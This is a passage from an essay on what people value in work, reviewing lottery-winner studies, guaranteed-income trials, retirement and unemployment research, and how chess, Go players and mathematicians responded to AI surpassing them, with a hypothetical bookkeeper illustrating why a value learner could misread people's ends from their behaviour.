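Survey answers are easier to compare with winners' behavior when people are asked how much they would cut back, as well as whether they would quit. Cesarini and colleagues cite an American survey in which people's answers about an imaginary lottery win implied that they would give up 37 cents of earnings per dollar of unearned income. That is close to the 41 cents after tax that American winners gave up by one of the measures above, though far more than the average of about 8 cents among Swedish winners. The methods differ, so the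 closeness of the American figures may be partly luck, but the comparison gives no reason to think that Americans are bad at predicting how they would respond to a windfall.

Arvey and colleagues also measured how central work was to people's lives by asking them to rate its importance and say how far they agreed with statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work." Winners who gave work a central place were less likely to have quit, even after allowing for age, education, occupation and job satisfaction. The relationship was strongest among people who had won the most and disappeared among those who had won little.

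This is what we should expect if some people value work for its own sake. A small prize leaves nearly everyone needing a wage, so people who love their work and people who merely put up with it all stay. The two groups can behave differently only when the prize is large. However, people answered the questions after they had won, in some cases more than ten years later. Someone who had quit might have come to think that work matters less, or might have said so to justify the decision. Arvey and colleagues found no link between the size of the prize and how important people considered work. This makes it less likely that winning had changed people's answers, but doesn't rule out that quitting had.

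### A thousand dollars a month

Researchers running cash trials can recruit people who don't play the lottery, and can ask them much more about how they spend their time. The largest recent American trial, organised by the research group OpenResearch, randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

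*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports that recipients' yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut back by about as much. Household income, excluding the payments, fell by roughly 29 cents for each dollar received.

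Participants recorded their days in a phone app, which showed how recipients used the time they no longer spent working. Leisure grew the most. Recipients also spent a little more time travelling (other than to work) and managing their money. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. People in their twenties may have studied more, though that result could be due to chance.

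"Leisure" includes both an evening with friends and an evening in front of the television, so it is hard to tell from this category what people wanted. The app distinguished social leisure from time alone, but neither increase was statistically reliable by itself.

The decrease in work was small for a payment this large, but a household on $42,000 a year still has plenty of uses for a wage, and everyone knew that the payments would stop after three years. In the final year, recipients took more steps to look for work. At the start, 44% of those with jobs had said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours, which suggests that many could not simply ask for a shorter week. A learner that overlooked these constraints and took the recipients to be secure would conclude that they mostly liked their jobs. The trial is better evidence of how people treat temporary extra money than of what they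 would do if they never had to earn again.

The German basic-income pilot gave a different result. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with a control group of about 1,580. All the participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middling incomes. The researchers reported in April 2025 that recipients had kept working about 40 hours a week on average, the same as the control group. Recipients also slept more, saw more of their friends, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives.

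The two trials' results may differ less than they seem to. The American trial found a drop in working time of an hour or so a week, which the German pilot, with only 122 recipients, could easily have missed. The participants also differed. All the Germans lived alone, so none could rely on a partner's income to work less, and none started out as poor as many of the Americans.

A wider review also leaves it unclear whether guaranteed income raises or lowers employment. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), American organisations ran at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the thirty had at least 500 recipients. Small trials can easily produce an increase or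 a decrease by chance, so the larger American trial deserves more weight than most of the others.

Its results on well-being also differ from those in Sweden. Recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second they were back at the control group's level. Swedish winners were still more satisfied after a decade, but they had money they could keep. The contrast fits the idea that people want lasting security, which three years of payments don't provide, although the two groups differed in many other ways.

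### Political and moral attitudes

Money might also change what people think is right or important, and lottery studies have found some such shifts. In 2006, the political scientists Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green reported that Americans who had won larger prizes were more opposed to inheritance taxes, though their broader political views differed little. In 2014, the economists Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald reported that British winners became more likely to support the Conservative Party and to think that ordinary people already got a fair share of the nation's wealth.

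The inheritance tax result could reflect a change in means with no change in ends. Someone who has always wanted to leave money to their children has little reason to mind the tax until they have money to leave. The British result on fairness is harder to explain this way, because it concerns what winners think other people deserve. But people may adopt a belief about fairness because it makes their good luck easier to enjoy.

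The OpenResearch trial found even less change. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that three years of payments had no effect on whether people voted and left most of their political preferences unchanged. Richer people tend to be more conservative about the economy in surveys, but the payments did not move recipients in that direction.

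There were small exceptions. Recipients felt warmer towards their state's governor. They also felt warmer towards their own racial group and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that the money put people in a better mood, which affected their answers to questions unrelated to the money.

There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and society, and even as something the government should require before it helps people, even though they were working less on average. So a person's own need for a wage can shrink without weakening their belief that people ought to work. An assistant that inferred Dana's moral views about work from how many hours she worked could easily get them backwards.

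### Growing up with plenty

Unlike people who receive a windfall partway through life, some people have grown up without the scarcity their grandparents knew, because their countries gradually became richer. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that this had changed what people in rich countries care about.

Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis is that people give the highest priority to whatever they need and don't have enough of. His socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them afterwards. If both are true, prosperity changes a country's values only slowly, as people who grew up with plenty replace older people who didn't.

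To test this, Inglehart asked people to choose the two most important national goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose the other two as postmaterialists. In six western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65. Among the youngest adults, the groups were about the same size.

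The strongest evidence for the theory comes from Inglehart and colleagues, who followed people born in the same years through more than three decades of surveys. Each generation became more materialist when inflation was high and less so when it fell, but the gaps between generations remained. People did not steadily become more materialist as they got older, as they would have if age alone explained the gaps.

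Critics doubt that the survey measures basic priorities. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list mentions rising prices but not unemployment. When inflation fell in the 1980s and jobs became the bigger worry, people anxious about the economy had less reason to choose prices, so some of them were classified as postmaterialists. In later experiments, Clarke and colleagues replaced the prices item with one about creating jobs, and many more people were classified as materialists.

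Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and the economy at the time of the survey explained people's answers better than childhood conditions did. Scott Flanagan objected that the list mixes two separate things, because someone can care a great deal about both money and free speech. These criticisms weaken the claim about childhood more than the claim about scarcity. If people's answers follow current prices and jobs, they are still prioritizing what they lack.

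A value learner faces a further problem if it uses people's priorities as evidence of their ends. People who have never gone hungry may rank free speech above cheap food but would still care intensely about food if it ran out. Such a ranking shows which goals people want more progress on now, and any want can drop in the ranking once it is satisfied, whether it is a means or an end. The ranking also concerns national goals, and someone's views about those may have little to do with whether they would like a job.

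Surveys suggest a modest decline in how much people value work. *To work or not to work* reports that in 1999, fewer than 20% of people in every European country surveyed except the United Kingdom said work was not important in their lives. By 2008, that share had risen in several countries. The share of Americans who said they would keep working after a lottery win also fell, from 80% to 66%, over a period when the country became much richer. Growing affluence could have slowly weakened people's attachment to work, but jobs, families and the make-up of the workforce also changed over the same period, and these surveys can't separate the causes.

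If Inglehart is right about childhood, lottery studies will understate how much people change under lasting abundance. Swedish and American winners grew up expecting to need a wage, chose their education with that in mind, and learned from their parents that adults work. A prize at 45 shows how someone raised under scarcity responds to abundance, which may be a poor guide to how someone like Dana's niece would respond.

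*Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examines unconditional cash payments to households. Children from poorer families were more likely to vote as adults if their household had received the money, but their parents' voting did not change. Voting is very different from wanting to work, but the result shows that studying only the adults who receive money can miss an effect on their children.

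If Inglehart's critics are right that people's priorities follow their present circumstances, adults should respond to money fairly soon. The small changes in attitudes over three years of payments would then be better evidence that those attitudes don't depend much on money. We can't yet tell whether Inglehart or his critics are right, because no trial has lasted long enough to compare adults who received money with people who grew up receiving it.

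### What a windfall leaves in place

Lottery winners who no longer need to earn still live among people who do. In Sweden, winners' spouses cut their earnings by only about half as much as the winners did, so many winners with free time had a partner who was still busy. Winners may therefore keep working more than people would if AI made wages unnecessary for everyone.

Winners' jobs also give them company, status and people who depend on them, and AI could take some of these away along with the wage.

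But status could make lottery winners give up work more readily than people would if AI made everyone rich. A winner becomes richer than the neighbours, and some people will respect that enough to make up for the lost job title. If everyone were rich, money would no longer set Dana apart, and she might look for status in work or some other achievement. We can't measure the size of this effect from lotteries, because a prize makes its winner richer than other people as well as richer than before.

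## What work gives besides pay: retirement, job loss and work without need

A lottery winner who keeps a job may love the work, or may want something else that comes with it. The psychologist Marie Jahoda tried to identify those other things. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed in the Depression. The researchers called the villagers' sudden free time a "tragic gift", because people squandered it and became increasingly dejected.

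Jahoda later built a theory on these findings. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests it. In this theory, pay is the manifest function of a job, the reason people usually give for having one. A job also has five latent functions, or unintended benefits. It structures the day, brings regular contact with people outside the family, lets workers feel useful as part of a shared purpose, gives them status, and keeps them active. Jahoda thought that everyone needs these five things, and that hobbies and volunteering seldom supply enough of them.

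If Jahoda was right, a job is a means to six things, and an income from AI would replace only one of them.

### What people without jobs lack

Paul and colleagues combined the results of 106 studies, mostly from Europe, North America and Australia. The table shows how many standard deviations two groups fall below employed people. A shortfall of 0.5 puts the average member of the group below about 69% of employed people.

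| Benefit | Unemployed people's shortfall | Retired people's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | No reliable difference |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No reliable difference |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| The five latent functions together | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Retired people lack the latent functions of work about as much as unemployed people do, which Paul and colleagues take as support for Jahoda. But few of the studies included retirees, and retirees are older than workers. Some of their shortfall in contact and activity may come from illness or friends dying.

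Students had only slightly less of the latent functions than employed people, and homemakers did not differ reliably from employed people. Paul and colleagues suggest this is because education resembles a job and many homemakers are on leave from a job. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any group that does well without a job might turn out to have some link to employment.

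The six benefits together accounted for 19% of the variation in people's mental health. Money had the strongest link when the other five were held constant, followed by shared purpose, time structure and status. Contact and activity added very little. These are correlations, and they may partly arise because depressed people see less purpose in what they do and are more likely to lose their jobs.

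### The same money with and without work

A woman in Marienthal said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life, and money was only part of the reason. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes her and reports an experiment that separates work from pay. The experiment took place in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who cannot legally take formal jobs there.

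The team randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups by block. About three days a week, the work group walked around their block four times a day and ticked off on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week on average. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, which the other groups also answered. The control group received 50 taka.

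After eight weeks, the work group scored 0.21 higher than the control group on an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. The cash group scored 0.06 higher, which could be chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group, compared with 0.15 in a separate trial that gave Rohingya mothers a year of counselling. People in the work group also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

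The team then offered the workers one more week at a wage that might be zero. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Around 55% preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for answering a short survey. The average participant had about 200 taka in savings. The paper's abstract gives 66% as the share who would give up cash to work unpaid. Nearly everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

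The offer resembles a removal test for pay, and a demanding one, because some people had to give up money to work. It shows that most of them did not want the job only for the wage. But the job still provided its other benefits, so the result doesn't show that anyone liked the task itself, which was counting neighbours.

Hussam and colleagues looked for the benefit of work that mattered most and found less support for Jahoda's list than one might expect. Workers had only slightly more conversations than the cash group, and the extra ones took place on their days off. A randomly chosen group of workers got a calendar of their working days, but the added structure made no difference to their well-being. Having a job was not enough by itself, because workers felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked.

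The clearest difference was in how people ranked their worth to their families, which was 0.17 standard deviations higher among workers than in the cash group. Nearly all of the difference came from men, who ranked themselves higher when they had work and lower when they got only cash.

This benefit might not last if AI gave every family an income. In a camp where hardly anyone has a wage, a man who brings one home provides something his family needs. His wage would matter much less to them if they already had an income. But breadwinning can't be the whole explanation, since a week of unpaid work brings home no money.

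The experiment also took place where people had little else to do. Participants spent about eight hours a day on what the researchers classed as leisure, such as napping or sitting idle. The job was light and part-time, and it lasted two months. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming the effect would be the same size elsewhere. Someone with Dana's options might well turn down an unpaid week of bookkeeping.

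### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal became the site of a second study of work in October 2020, when its municipality, Gramatneusiedl, began to guarantee a job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2022) report in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* that people could decline without penalty. Participants trained for up to eight weeks, then took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or worked in a new social enterprise that offered childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. Some designed their own projects.

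The economists evaluated the programme by pairing similar participants and randomly choosing who in each pair started first, and by comparing the town with similar towns. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that participants' economic and non-economic well-being improved, but their physical health and preferences did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, with no sign that other people lost jobs as a result.

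The jobs were paid, so the trial can't separate work from pay as the camp experiment did. The 2022 version found some evidence that people waiting to join already had higher well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in other towns, though they had not yet met any colleagues or done any work. Some of a job's benefits may therefore come from expecting to have one, which includes expecting a wage.

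### What retirees miss

Retirement removes a job's latent functions while a pension replaces much of the pay, so it tests what people want from work besides money. Far more people retire than win a large lottery prize.

In *Life Courses and Retirement Adjustment Among Men and Women in the Netherlands* (2025), Firat, Visser and Henkens asked 4,267 Dutch retirees how much they missed four aspects of work. The table gives the share who missed each at least "fairly" much.

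| Aspect of work | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Social contacts | 47% | 51% |
| Having a role in society | 37% | 42% |
| Income | 29% | 28% |
| Prestige | 16% | 19% |

These answers are better evidence of what people want than the shortfalls found in the meta-analysis, because people can lack something without missing it. Retirees in the meta-analysis had much less social contact than workers, but about half of these Dutch retirees missed their work contacts little or not at all. This counts against the view that everyone needs what a job supplies, unless those retirees were getting it elsewhere.

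What people missed about work also depended on their careers and marital histories. Damman, Henkens and Kalmijn (2013), in *Missing Work After Retirement*, followed 1,004 Dutch workers into retirement. People who had risen steeply in their forties missed status more than those who had not risen, by 0.44 standard deviations, but missed money less. Divorced people without a partner missed social contacts and status more than people who had stayed married.

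Circumstances mattered about as much. People who had retired entirely by choice missed money, contacts and status less than other retirees did, by more than 0.4 standard deviations for each. People in good health also missed all three less. In a simple comparison of retirees with workers, the effects of illness or forced retirement could therefore look like the effects of no longer having a job.

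### Retiring because of a birthday

Pension rules offer a way around this problem. Americans can first claim a Social Security pension at 62. People aged 62 are only slightly less healthy than people aged 61, but many more of them retire. If something else in their lives also changes abruptly at 62, retirement is the likely cause.

In 2021, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans used pension ages in this way with data on about 8,000 Americans. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. In 2011, Norma Coe and Gema Zamarro used the pension ages of different European countries and found that retirement improved general health.

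The American result is the opposite of what Jahoda's theory predicts. It applies to people who retire because they become eligible for a pension, and may not hold for someone who would have kept working until 75. But it suggests that some jobs provide so little purpose that people find more at home.

Pension ages don't remove every confound. *Historical and Cross-Country Differences in Life Satisfaction Across Retirement* points out that pension ages also affect when people consider it appropriate to retire. Someone who stops work at pension age gains both free time and other people's approval for having it.

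That approval seems to matter a good deal. In the meta-analysis, unemployed people had much less status than workers, but retirees had only slightly less. In 2014, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They had no job before or after, so a change in colleagues or daily routine can't explain the increase. The economists' explanation is that nobody expects retired people to be looking for work.

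It is hard to know whether people would treat a life without work under AI more like retirement or more like unemployment. If Dana's neighbours still thought a healthy woman of 50 should have a job, she might keep working as a bookkeeper to avoid their disapproval. She would look devoted to bookkeeping, but might stop within a year of the neighbours changing their minds.

### Do people's values change when they stop working?

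People's values may also change when they retire. Psychologists often measure such changes with questionnaires developed by Shalom Schwartz, which ask about broad values such as security, achievement, power and concern for others. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports that Schwartz names retirement among the life events that might change adults' values. Older people tend to care more than younger people about tradition, security and the welfare of others, and less about novelty and personal success.

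But a survey taken at one time can't show why. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that such surveys are poor at separating the effects of ageing, generation and life events, and that only a handful of studies have followed the same adults over time. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes some of the best known. In German data, career success became less important to people over their lives. Among English police trainees studied before their training and nine months after it, values that were already strong tended to become stronger, which suggests that people choose transitions that suit the values they have. Workers who already care less about their careers may likewise choose to retire sooner.

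The most direct evidence on retirement, which uses different scales, comes from *Does Retirement Change What Individuals Value in Life?* (2022). Grünwald, Damman and Henkens asked 5,034 Dutch workers in their early sixties how important four aims were in their lives, and asked again three years later, by which time about half had fully retired. The table compares those who retired voluntarily with those who stayed in their jobs, allowing for differences in age, health, wealth and earlier answers.

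| Aim | Change after voluntary retirement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Social status | −0.24 |
| Developing oneself | −0.19 |
| Passing things on to younger people | −0.16 |
| Contributing to society | −0.15 |

These changes are small. The largest is for status, and even there the average retiree would still rate it as more important than about 41% of comparable workers did. If people had cared about learning new things only because their jobs required it, they should have cared far less about it once they retired.

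Ageing alone is unlikely to explain why people rated contributing to society lower, since the comparison allowed for age and older people usually care more about others' welfare. A few years at home may slightly weaken an aim that a workplace had encouraged. But the ratings don't show whether people hold these aims for their own sake.

An assistant could not detect such small changes in one person. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports a survey of Australian adults who answered twice, two years apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.58 for the most stable value, self-direction, and 0.26 for the least stable, power. If Dana rated status lower a year after she stopped work, that might just be ordinary variation in her answers.

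### The job, or what came with it

After retiring, people mostly keep the aims they had while working, but many seem content to pursue them through something other than a job. In *Meaning making in retirement transition*, a study of Slovak retirees, work was still one of the most important sources of meaning after retirement, but it now consisted mainly of housework, gardening or temporary jobs.

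Damman and colleagues found that people missed their work contacts less the longer they had been retired, by about 0.06 standard deviations a year. They found no such decline in how much people missed the money or status. Retirees may have replaced their colleagues with other people, in which case they had wanted company and the office was a means to it. Or they may have come to care less about company. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and the difference matters for what an assistant should offer someone who has just stopped work.

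Volunteers seem to provide clearer evidence of substitution. In the study by Firat and colleagues, about a fifth of the men had volunteered for most of their adult lives. They missed prestige and having a role in society less than men with more conventional careers did, as we would expect if volunteering already gave them both. But they also missed income less, which volunteering doesn't provide. They may already have been better off or more contented, which could also explain why they missed prestige and a role in society less. They did not reliably miss their work contacts less, so volunteering had apparently not replaced their colleagues.

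Other retirees stay attached to the work itself. Damman and Henkens (2015), in *Postretirement Work Role Residuals*, asked 860 retirees whether they still kept up with developments in their field, did similar work as a hobby, or liked to talk about their old job. Their former work played only a minor role for most, but it remained important to a considerable share, especially those who had held higher-level jobs or often worked overtime. Of the three behaviors, doing similar work as a hobby is the best sign that someone values the activity, while talking about an old job may only be a way to hold on to the status it gave.

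*Approaches to Enhancing and Sustaining Engagement in Post-Retirement Work*, a review published in 2025, cites 35 studies that found retirees who return to paid work do so partly for community, identity, purpose or structure. *Motivational Drivers of Temporal Dynamics in Postretirement Work* describes a theory that retirees keep working for as long as they need one of these benefits and the job supplies it. The theory predicts that someone who works for companionship will work less after finding it elsewhere.

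A value learner that checked only whether Dana still worked after her income was secure could not tell whether she liked the work itself or the company it gave her. Suppose she still works on 69% of days. On the scale used earlier, she may like a day's work by 0.8, or she may dislike it by 1 but get company worth 1.8 to her. Working has the same advantage of 0.8 in both cases.

| | Likes the work | Works for company |
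|---|---|---|
| Days worked once income is secure | 69% | 69% |
| Days worked once she also has company on days off | 69% | 27% |

In the second case, she may not have noticed that she works for the company of other people, because her job has provided it every weekday for thirty years.

She could find out without giving up her job. Suppose she joins a weekday-morning choir and makes good friends there. If she then starts turning clients away, she was probably working for companionship. If she keeps every client, she may like the bookkeeping itself, or she may like knowing that the clients would be in a mess without her, which a choir can't give her.

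## Activities that machines now do better

If software kept her clients' books better than Dana could, the clients would no longer need her to do it, and she would find out how much she had liked being needed. Chess players have been in a similar position since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Players of the board game Go followed in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Mathematicians followed in 2026. All of them could carry on after machines caught up, so what they did next is evidence of what they had wanted.

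### Chess and Go

Chess has more players than ever. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures show that people will happily play a game that a phone plays better than the world champion. They don't show that computers helped the game, because many of the accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy brought in a lot of them. People also prefer to watch other people play. Hardly anyone watches the tournaments between chess programs, although the programs play at a standard no human can approach.

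In 2020, the economists Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners used a chess program to grade the moves in more than 24,000 professional games from the previous 125 years. They found that human play had improved too, and they think computer training may be part of the reason.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professional Go players' moves with those of a superhuman program and found that the players had adapted to AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players' decisions became better and more original after such programs appeared. The improvement remained when the analysis excluded every move that matched the program's choice, so players had done more than memorise its moves.

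Better play shows that people still train hard. For professionals, that is weak evidence that they love the game, because they can still win prize money by beating other humans.

Chess and Go are also weaker removal tests than they look. A program can supply the best move in any position, but most players want to beat the person across the board, and no machine can do that for them. Someone who wins by secretly copying a program's moves has cheated. Dana would be in a similar position if clients in her town insisted on a human bookkeeper and compared her only with other humans.

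Amateurs had little to lose, because thousands of people already played better than they did. Lee was one of the few for whom the machine changed what winning meant. Nordot reported that he retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He later recalled in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024) that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing". Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he could no longer enjoy playing and thought people had lost their awe for originality. He said in another interview that learning Go from AI felt like looking at the answer sheet.

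Lee could still have won titles, but he could no longer be the best at Go or be sure that a move he invented was new. If those were what he wanted, his retirement doesn't mean that he had played only for money or fame. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been the only reason he left. Shin Jin-seo, who was still a teenager when Lee retired and soon became the world's top-ranked player, is known for studying with AI.

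### What mathematicians want from a proof

In mathematics, machines now produce proofs, on which researchers build their careers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the proof as an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true but are still working out why.

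A proof can give its author at least four things, and AI affects each of them differently.

| What a proof gives | What AI does to it |
|---|---|
| Truth | Supplies it without the effort |
| Understanding | Offers explanations, which people still have to follow for themselves |
| Credit | Makes it harder to earn |
| A livelihood | May make it harder to earn, without replacing the income |

Only the first row shows a function being fully removed. People still need credit and a livelihood as much as before but have fewer ways to get them, so those cases are closer to the one in which an earthquake destroyed the supermarket's chocolate.

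The best-known survey on the subject is *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of these, 69.9% said they were less likely to continue in academic mathematics than a couple of months earlier. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to respond, and the three researchers who ran it call it an informal temperature check. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

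*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports, from the survey's charts, that 76% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. A month's work on a problem is now less likely to lead to a paper, and a paper is less likely to lead to a job. That alone would reduce motivation, even for someone who enjoyed the work as much as ever, so we can't conclude that 70% of respondents love mathematics less.

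Spending would mislead a value learner just as badly, because a learner given only payment data would infer that the people paying for AI like it. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% used their own money. Yet of those who said how they felt about using AI for research, 55% disliked it and only 31% liked it. One respondent would prefer never to use AI but feared being left behind.

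A question about how respondents would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on comes closer to a removal test. Eighty-six people said they would be very unhappy and six very happy. Anyone who wanted only the answer should have been pleased, so most must have wanted something else. The question can't show whether that was credit, a career or the pleasure of finding the answer themselves. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would still work on the problem, without looking at the solution, if they had a salary for life.

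The written comments in Brandenberger and colleagues show how much people differ. One person wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another was excited to see AI's solutions to questions they cared about but missed struggling with the problems. A third compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which they could cross, trusting every plank, without ever touching the rock of the valley. They meant that they knew the proof was correct but not why.

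In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the postdoc Arpan Sadhukhan describes enjoying an idea's discovery even when others already know it, and being happier still when the idea seems new. Papers written with substantial help from AI brought Sadhukhan far less happiness. By this account, discovery is partly an end in itself, and AI doesn't remove that part of its value because anyone can still rediscover a theorem. The extra happiness depends on the result being new, and AI makes new results harder for a person to find.

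One survey respondent thought it inconsistent to find mathematics beautiful but quit because AI does it better. That is right about people who mainly want to contemplate mathematics. But someone who also wants to discover theorems can quit without being inconsistent, just as someone can love music and stop composing when nobody needs new songs.

Quitting can even be a sign of how much someone values the activity. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student says they will leave academia because they expect a mathematician's job to become organising and interpreting what machines find. They love spending months failing at a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one. They say neither job security nor AI's superior ability is the reason. If the student is right about their own motives, they are leaving because they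 want the struggle for its own sake.

### Did mathematicians always want understanding?

Senior mathematicians mostly say that proofs were never the goal of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University, quoted in the Taipei Times (2026), calls published theorems and proofs the "residue" of what a community knows. On a panel recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh compared mathematics to storytelling, with proofs as part of its grammar. Ravi Vakil agreed and insisted that mathematicians had always valued this.

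The mathematics profession used to behave as though proofs mattered most. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until the end of August, being first to prove a theorem was still the main yardstick for hiring and promotion. A sceptic may therefore compare mathematicians who now play down proofs to Elster's fox, who decided that the grapes were sour once he couldn't reach them. But the profession's past behaviour doesn't refute Vakil, because counting theorems was a reasonable way to find people who understood a subject while only they could prove hard theorems in it. Hiring committees could treat the means as the end for decades without doing much harm. The difference became important only when machines could produce the theorems without anyone understanding them.

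DeepTech reports that younger mathematicians in a survey also ranked understanding a field deeply as their favourite aspect of mathematics, followed by creating or appreciating beauty and then solving problems. They answered after AI had begun to solve famous problems, so their preferences may have adapted too.

Understanding may not be all they want. The survey also asked whether they would still want a career in mathematics if its main creative task became "proof digestion", meaning everything that helps the community understand a proof once it has been checked. More than half said no. Some doubted that anyone would pay for such work, which is again a worry about livelihood. But others may want the understanding that comes from finding a proof themselves, which they can't get from an explanation.

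Changes in hiring may help separate these motives. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect an end to the "ownership culture" built on who published first, and propose judging candidates more on talks, discussion and mentoring. If universities did this, being first would no longer help anyone get a job. Mathematicians who still raced to be first would presumably want the credit for its own sake, or for the admiration it brings.

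People with less at stake seem calmer about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, finds it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". Kirov, who does mathematics as a hobby, is happy to have AI as a patient teacher at all hours, but admits that optimism is easier for someone whose career doesn't depend on mathematics. This fits the idea that much of the distress is about jobs, although hobbyists may also want different things from mathematics.

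In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own engineers and researchers, based on a survey of 132 of them and 53 interviews. Some missed being absorbed in writing code by hand. One had thought they enjoyed writing code, but discovered that they enjoyed what they got out of it. That person would probably have given the wrong answer to a removal test a year earlier. The participants worked for a company that sells coding tools and still had well-paid jobs, so the study is weak evidence of how common each reaction is.

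### Wanting to be needed

Dana's wish to be needed raises a harder problem, because AI can't satisfy it by providing more. Being needed follows the same formula as the worth of a means, except that the benefit goes to someone else:

how much a client needs Dana = (how much the client prefers sound accounts to a mess) × (chance of sound accounts with her − chance without her)

Once software keeps the books as well as Dana does, the second factor is 0. The client has lost nothing, but Dana is no longer needed, and the software can't restore that because its success is what ended it. In the removal test, we imagine that every benefit arrives without the activity, which is impossible when one of the benefits is being needed to provide the others.

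Her wish to be needed can therefore continue with nothing to satisfy it. Suppose her income is already secure, a day's work is worth −1 to her, and being needed for a day is worth 1.8. She works on 69% of days while her clients need her, and on 27% once software looks after them. Someone who worked only for security, as in reading A, would show the same drop when security no longer required work.

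| | Worked for security | Worked to be needed |
|---|---|---|
| What AI provides | Security for her | Accounts for her clients |
| Days worked before | 69% | 69% |
| Days worked after | 27% | 27% |
| Average change in her daily reward | Gain of about 1.0 | Loss of about 0.8 |

A learner could not infer from the drop alone whether AI had made her life better or worse. How she spent her free days might offer a clue. She could enjoy them if she had worked for security, but if she had worked to be needed, she might start looking for someone else who needed her, perhaps by volunteering or minding a neighbour's children.

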